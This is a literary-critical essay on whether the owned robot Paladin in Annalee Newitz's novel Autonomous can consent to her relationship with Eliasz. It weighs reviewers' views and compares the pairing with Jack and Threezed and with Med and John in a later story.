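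Newitz still objects to the idea of owning a mind. In a 2026 interview, *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz* (Worthington, 2026), they said that the heads of AI companies describe human-level AI both as a god and as a product to sell. If a company built and owned such a mind, Newitz said, it would create "a new group of slaves". They doubt that today's language models will lead to such a mind, and think that arguments about AI often replace arguments about how humans treat each other. In KQED's *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz* (2026), they described the business model of most AI companies as building people and then buying and selling them. Although Newitz is a "ruthless anthropomorphizer" who can feel compassion for a microphone, they aren't convinced that current models are people.

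Newitz's recent novella *Automatic Noodle* follows four robots with limited civil rights who run a noodle restaurant in San Francisco. Discussing it in KQED's *Exploited Robots and a Commitment to Community Populate 2060's San Francisco*, Newitz complained that AI companies advertise their future products as a menace that needs controlling. Newitz would like people to prepare as well for robots who have feelings and friendships and just want to get by. One of the four, Stay Behind, is a former soldier who has never considered what work he might enjoy. While helping to paint the restaurant, he discovers that he loves interior decorating. Paladin also gives up military work, but she leaves with the man her attachment programs were steering her towards.

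## Whether Paladin can consent to Eliasz

Paladin agrees to sleep with Eliasz, enjoys it and stays with him after he frees her. Between two free adults, that would normally be enough to show consent, but Paladin has an owner, runs attachment programs and knows very little about human life. This puts in doubt three things that consent requires: that she can refuse, has her own reasons for agreeing, and roughly understands what she is agreeing to.

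Being owned makes it risky for Paladin to refuse Eliasz. The African Federation assigned Paladin to protect him, so Paladin would still have to work beside him after turning him down, and any botadmin could read about the refusal in Paladin's memories and edit them. Paladin's programs also affect what Paladin wants. In *Subversion of the Human Aura*, N. Katherine Hayles (2023) quotes a passage in which Paladin trusts Eliasz just as he trusts Lee, the technician who repairs him, because hidden programs produce both feelings. Paladin is also only three months old and has never met a robot with a human lover.

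These problems don't all end at the same time. In Vancouver, the temporary autonomy key lets Paladin see her programs while the Federation still owns her. Eliasz later ends the ownership by buying out her contract, but the programs are apparently still running. She learns more about humans throughout the mission, until Med destroys the brain she used to read their faces. Whether she can consent may therefore differ from one scene to the next.

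### Critics who doubt Paladin's consent

Mandelo writes in *Degrees of Ownership* that Paladin "in a sense, cannot consent", because loyalty and attachment programs are always running in the background. He thinks the novel explores this in a complex way, and he credits Eliasz with seeking as much consent as he can.

Paladin expects Bug, the robot activist, to be harsher and deny both her choices and her love. The denial of choice applies to everyone under indenture, including humans without attachment programs, and it stops applying to Paladin when Eliasz buys her contract. The denial of love would still apply to a free Paladin for as long as she kept those programs. She doesn't argue against either denial. The narrator answers only that she had nothing else, which rather helps Bug's case, because her consent means less if she had no alternatives.

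The novel also gives readers a reason to distrust the consent of people under indenture. Hayles describes a student, David, who repeats the official claim that humans enter indenture only as adults and by choice. Threezed, whose mother sold him to an indenture school when he was five, sarcastically thanks David for "the little property lesson". Newitz told Carroll that the novel is about the future of slavery and the euphemisms people invent for it, and joked that humans in 2144 have the "lucky right" to sell themselves. Readers who recognize "choice" as one of those euphemisms will probably be wary when Paladin chooses Eliasz.

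Nisi Shawl, who reviewed the book for The Seattle Times in September 2017, found that the relationship closely parallels the power dynamics of slavery in the United States, and thought the novel was worse for it. Newitz meant readers to think about slavery. The parallel isn't exact, since Eliasz doesn't own Paladin during the mission. But he is a free man whom her owner has ordered her to protect, and her software makes her want to please him, so she is hardly in a better position to refuse than if he did. The comparison is most damaging to the ending, where the couple leave for a happy future together.

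Nussbaum also liked the romance less than she suspects Newitz wanted her to. Eliasz means well, she writes, but never truly understands the person he claims to love. She sides with Threezed, who writes that "Every master loves to fuck a slave." But she still sees Paladin as an intelligent being who makes choices and value judgments within very narrow limits, and is making the best of a bad situation.

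### Feelings that are partly Paladin's own

One of these value judgments is unrelated to Eliasz. Writer of Minds observes that Paladin comes to feel better when she doesn't destroy innocent robot bystanders, if she can still complete her mission. The Federation had little reason to install that preference in a weapon. If Paladin can develop a scruple about killing that nobody planned, she could develop feelings about Eliasz in the same way.

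In *Autonomous (2017)*, a review on the Robotics Through Science Fiction website, Robin Murphy (2018) argues that Paladin explores sex "as an assertion of her autonomy", choosing something beyond what her makers programmed her for. Nobody designed Paladin for sex, but a program that makes her want to please Eliasz could still lead her to want sex with him if that would please him. Murphy also gives Paladin more initiative than the novel does. She writes that Paladin at first prefers "he" and later asks to be called "she", but in the novel humans assigned the first pronoun and Eliasz proposed the second.

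The Kirkus reviewer takes the more moderate view that Paladin's feelings are partly programmed and partly "personally generated". The reviewer finds them believable because Paladin is new and naive and has known little human kindness, but Eliasz's feelings seem more like a sexual kink that almost any robot of Paladin's type might have set off.

Paladin's different responses to Lee and Eliasz give some support to this mixed account. His programs make him trust both men, but he falls in love only with Eliasz, the first person to look at him as though he might have an opinion. That reason seems to be Paladin's own. It is still troubling, because Paladin finds ordinary courtesy so remarkable only after being treated as equipment. Even without the attachment programs, ownership would have left him unusually easy to win over.

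El-Mohtar is more sympathetic to Paladin's inexperience. She was moved to laughter and tears by a genderless robot "building romance and sexuality from first principles", through internet searches, talks with other AIs and awkward experiments. Everyone begins a first relationship without experience, and nobody thinks this alone makes consent impossible. Paladin also sensibly asks for advice from Fang, who is older. Fang warns him that Eliasz may not even realise that he wants sex, and that humans who treat robots as if they had human bodies and emotions can cause misunderstandings or even deaths. So Paladin knows something of the risks by the time he reaches Casablanca, but he still hasn't heard from a robot who has been through it.

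Harrison, in Strange Horizons, questions the standard itself. He argues that even free humans are never perfectly autonomous, and that this is good and necessary because people give up some of their freedom for each other and for society. He considers human indenture especially malevolent because it extends this truth into slavery. He finds some hope in the possibility that characters can still give up freedom voluntarily, as Eliasz does when he abandons the mission in order to save Paladin. The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that love must be free of all influence. But it fits Eliasz much better than Paladin, because he has freedom to give up and she can't make that kind of sacrifice while she is owned.

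### Whether Eliasz asks

Harrison writes that Eliasz treats Paladin better than Jack treats Threezed, partly because he asks permission. Larrodera-Arcega writes instead that Eliasz uses his position of power to touch Paladin and violate her physical intimacy without asking. Each is right about some scenes.

Eliasz doesn't ask for Paladin's consent at the shooting range. In the passage Larrodera-Arcega quotes, he remarks that the guns are wired into Paladin's nervous system, says, "You can feel my hand," and keeps touching them. He knows Paladin feels his touch, so he can't think he is merely handling a weapon.

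In Casablanca Eliasz does ask, but he doesn't accept the first answer. Paladin objects that Eliasz himself has called such things wrong, and Eliasz insists. Paladin is repeating Eliasz's rule and hasn't said what he himself wants, so Eliasz isn't quite overriding a refusal, but he doesn't try to find out what Paladin wants. Larrodera-Arcega describes Paladin's agency in these encounters as "dubious" and quotes the narrator's statement that the robot "did not resist", which falls well short of agreement. Paladin hopes the next day that it will happen again, but Eliasz had no way of knowing that at the time.

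Eliasz asks Paladin most clearly about the pronoun, which he needs to feel less ashamed. He doesn't consult her when he later buys her contract, a decision that affects her far more.

Asking for Paladin's consent may not have helped much anyway. Larrodera-Arcega writes that Eliasz is somewhat aware that code is causing Paladin's feelings, but continues regardless. If he suspects that the software would make her say yes, he can't learn much from her answer. Mandelo seems to allow for this by writing that Eliasz asks consent "as much as he can". But Eliasz could have waited until Paladin was free.

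Reviewers have said much less about Eliasz's consent, although he is drugged on that first night and Paladin isn't. Paladin samples his blood on contact, so could presumably tell. By the standards people usually apply to each other, a sober partner should have put him to bed and left him there, especially a partner whose job was to protect him. But Eliasz starts the encounter, and he wants to continue the next day when he is sober. In a 2017 interview by Adam McGovern for *THIS*, a series on the website HiLobrow, Newitz said there may be no final truth about what Eliasz feels, because he may not know or may feel two equally compelling things at once. If so, his refusal when sober and his desire when drugged could both be sincere.

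Perhaps, therefore, neither of them properly consented in Casablanca, but Eliasz still bears more of the responsibility. He has decades of experience and can leave the partnership, while Paladin is following a man he was built to obey and has nobody to tell him how a drug affects a human's ability to consent.

Paladin isn't fully open with Eliasz either. At the shooting range, he hides how much he can sense. The narrator says Paladin saw no point in "reminding" Eliasz, as if Eliasz had known and forgotten, but Eliasz would surely have behaved differently if he had remembered.

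### Jack and Threezed

Newitz also wrote a relationship between Jack, who is free, and Threezed, who is indentured, and readers can use it to check their reaction to Paladin and Eliasz. After Jack kills Threezed's owner, Threezed, who is about twenty, offers to "repay" her with sex. According to Harrison, Jack wonders whether he is manipulating her or whether indenture has trained him to show gratitude this way. When she asks whether he is certain, he answers with a bow that the narrator calls "an ambiguous gesture of obedience and consent", and Jack takes it as a yes.

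Larrodera-Arcega explains why Threezed could hardly have refused Jack. Without a franchise or work experience, he would probably end up back in indenture or in prostitution, so he depends on her goodwill. Nussbaum thinks Jack clearly knows that he is trying to secure his place with her. As the weeks pass, however, Jack starts to believe in his affection. When she kisses him, his response feels "sloppy and real" to her.

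The line about masters and slaves comes from Threezed's blog, which the reader discovers late in the novel. Harrison takes it as Threezed's verdict on Jack, and adds something Threezed leaves out, the horror of a master who wants to believe that the slave loves them back. Threezed's attitude to Jack may be more complicated, since Larrodera-Arcega thinks he does develop feelings for her. Writer of Minds even sees him as a loyal companion whom Jack should have kept, and blames her for sleeping with him and then getting rid of him. But even if he grew to care for her, that doesn't show he was free to refuse her at the start.

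Newitz told Recursor.tv that some readers find Jack and Threezed cute, but that Newitz wanted people to notice that the relationship "is coercive" and that it is a problem for Jack to have sex with him. Newitz partly excused Jack because she is panicking and thinks she has a week to live.

If Jack's relationship with Threezed is coercive, it is hard to see why Eliasz's with Paladin isn't. Harrison's point about permission doesn't distinguish them, because Jack asks too, and her "Are you sure?" is at least as careful as anything Eliasz says in Casablanca. Legal ownership doesn't distinguish them either. Jack never owns Threezed and Eliasz doesn't own Paladin during the mission, but both have power over someone the law treats as property. Eliasz loves Paladin, while Jack keeps her distance from Threezed. That is a good reason to think Eliasz treats his partner better, but it doesn't affect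 whether Paladin could have said no.

The cases differ more in the indentured partner's mind. Threezed sleeps with Jack for reasons he understands, and he keeps his own opinion of her. Newitz pointed out to McGovern that Threezed grew up with private thoughts and chose to publish them, whereas Paladin knew from the moment she became aware that other people could read hers. Threezed could bow to Jack and then describe her on his blog as one more master. Paladin could not form such a judgment in private, and her programs made it harder for her to form one at all. She has less reason than Threezed to fear abandonment, but she is also less able to notice that someone is using her.

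Newitz hasn't called Paladin's relationship coercive in the same plain terms, and compares it to a first love affair. But when Recursor.tv asked about their influences, Newitz named Octavia Butler, an American science fiction writer who often wrote about slavery and colonialism. They said that Butler shows how slavery affects owners as well as slaves, with "no easy answers", and that this was in the back of their mind when writing about both couples. They told HuffPost that Butler's novels "never let anyone off the hook". *Autonomous* is gentler with Eliasz than that, since no character ever says about him what Threezed says about Jack.

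### A robot who says no

Newitz returned to Threezed in a short story, *Old Media* (2019), set in August 2145. He now calls himself John Chen, works in a clothes shop and shares a flat in Saskatoon with Med. Jack bought him a franchise before she went into hiding, and he has taken her surname. But the narrator, who follows John's point of view, calls her his "new master", who wasn't like the others "at least in some ways". John is grateful to Jack, but he still doesn't remember her as a girlfriend.

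One night John asks Med why she never sleeps with anyone. She says she hasn't installed any programs for sexual desire. Some of her siblings have, and they seem happy, but it never interested her. John suggests she install them and try it with him. When she repeats that she isn't interested, he asks how she can know without trying. Med takes her hand away, moves back a little and tells him that sex isn't to her taste, adding, "It doesn't mean I don't love you."

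John is confused, but he gives up on sex and asks whether there is something else she has always wanted to do with somebody who loves her. Med says she would like to try sleeping. Robots rarely sleep, partly because humans might steal them while they are shut down. John, who is afraid of being captured himself, promises that she is safe in their flat, and she falls asleep holding his hand.

The story is close to a controlled comparison with the novel. Med has never had an owner, decides for herself which desires to install and knows humans well. John presses her after her first answer, as Eliasz presses Paladin, but Med can refuse without losing her home, her job or her memories. John then asks what she would enjoy, a question that Eliasz doesn't seem to ask Paladin. John and Med more or less find what the Writer of Minds reviewer wishes Eliasz and Paladin had found, "a love language they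 can both speak".

Med's love also runs on software. She tells John that even if she isolated every program she uses to think about him, she couldn't explain all the ways he occupies her mind. So a robot's love needn't be false just because it involves programs. Paladin's programs are a problem because her owner benefits from them and she had no chance to decline them.

### Consent after the fact

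Larrodera-Arcega is the most hopeful critic about Paladin's consent. She agrees that it is dubious at first, but argues that Paladin shapes her own desires once she can revisit and reinterpret her memories. She notices that the narration loses its romantic tone as soon as Paladin gets the key, as if a fantasy had lifted, but the feelings remain. After Eliasz buys Paladin's contract, the couple can "rewrite" their relationship from a more equal position, though they can't start from scratch.

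Paladin's approval of her programs is open to the objection that she is still running them when she reviews them. If objeta makes her love Eliasz, it may also make her approve of having loved him, much as a worker on Zacuity would probably give the drug a good review. The objection can't be decisive, because it would also rule out any human's judgment of their own upbringing. The programs also don't stop Paladin from doubting, because she works out for herself what Bug would say. A better test would be to switch the programs off for a while and then decide whether she wanted them back. She seems never to try this, so her approval carries some weight, but less than if she had tried it and still approved.

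Her later approval also doesn't show that she consented in Casablanca, because people can forgive something, or come to be glad of it, without having agreed to it at the time. Larrodera-Arcega's argument is much stronger for the relationship after Paladin is free than for the months before.

By the end of the novel, most of the obstacles to Paladin's consent are gone. Nobody owns her or can read her thoughts, and she can change her own programs. Mandelo says that Eliasz buys and releases her contract so that she can make her own choices about their relationship. But the purchase also makes him her rescuer, and Threezed's offer to Jack shows what a person raised as property may feel they owe a rescuer. Paladin has also just lost her ability to read Eliasz's face.

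Hayles notes that both partners are maimed before they can be together, Eliasz by giving up his built-in weapons when he resigns. This reminds her of Mr Rochester in *Jane Eyre*, who loses his sight and a hand before Jane marries him. But Jane has already left Rochester once and returns with her own money, so nobody can doubt that she means it. The essay *All Robot Love Stories Are Conversations About Consent* (2018) describes a similar separation between Finn, a robot, and Cat, the human he loves. Everyone around Finn ignores or misunderstands his ability to consent. When Cat's father gives him his autonomy, Finn takes a job on the Moon to get away from his feelings. He and Cat decide to be together only later.

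Paladin's decision to go to Mars is probably the first time she can really consent to Eliasz. Her consent would be more convincing if, like Jane and Finn, she had first spent time free and away from him.
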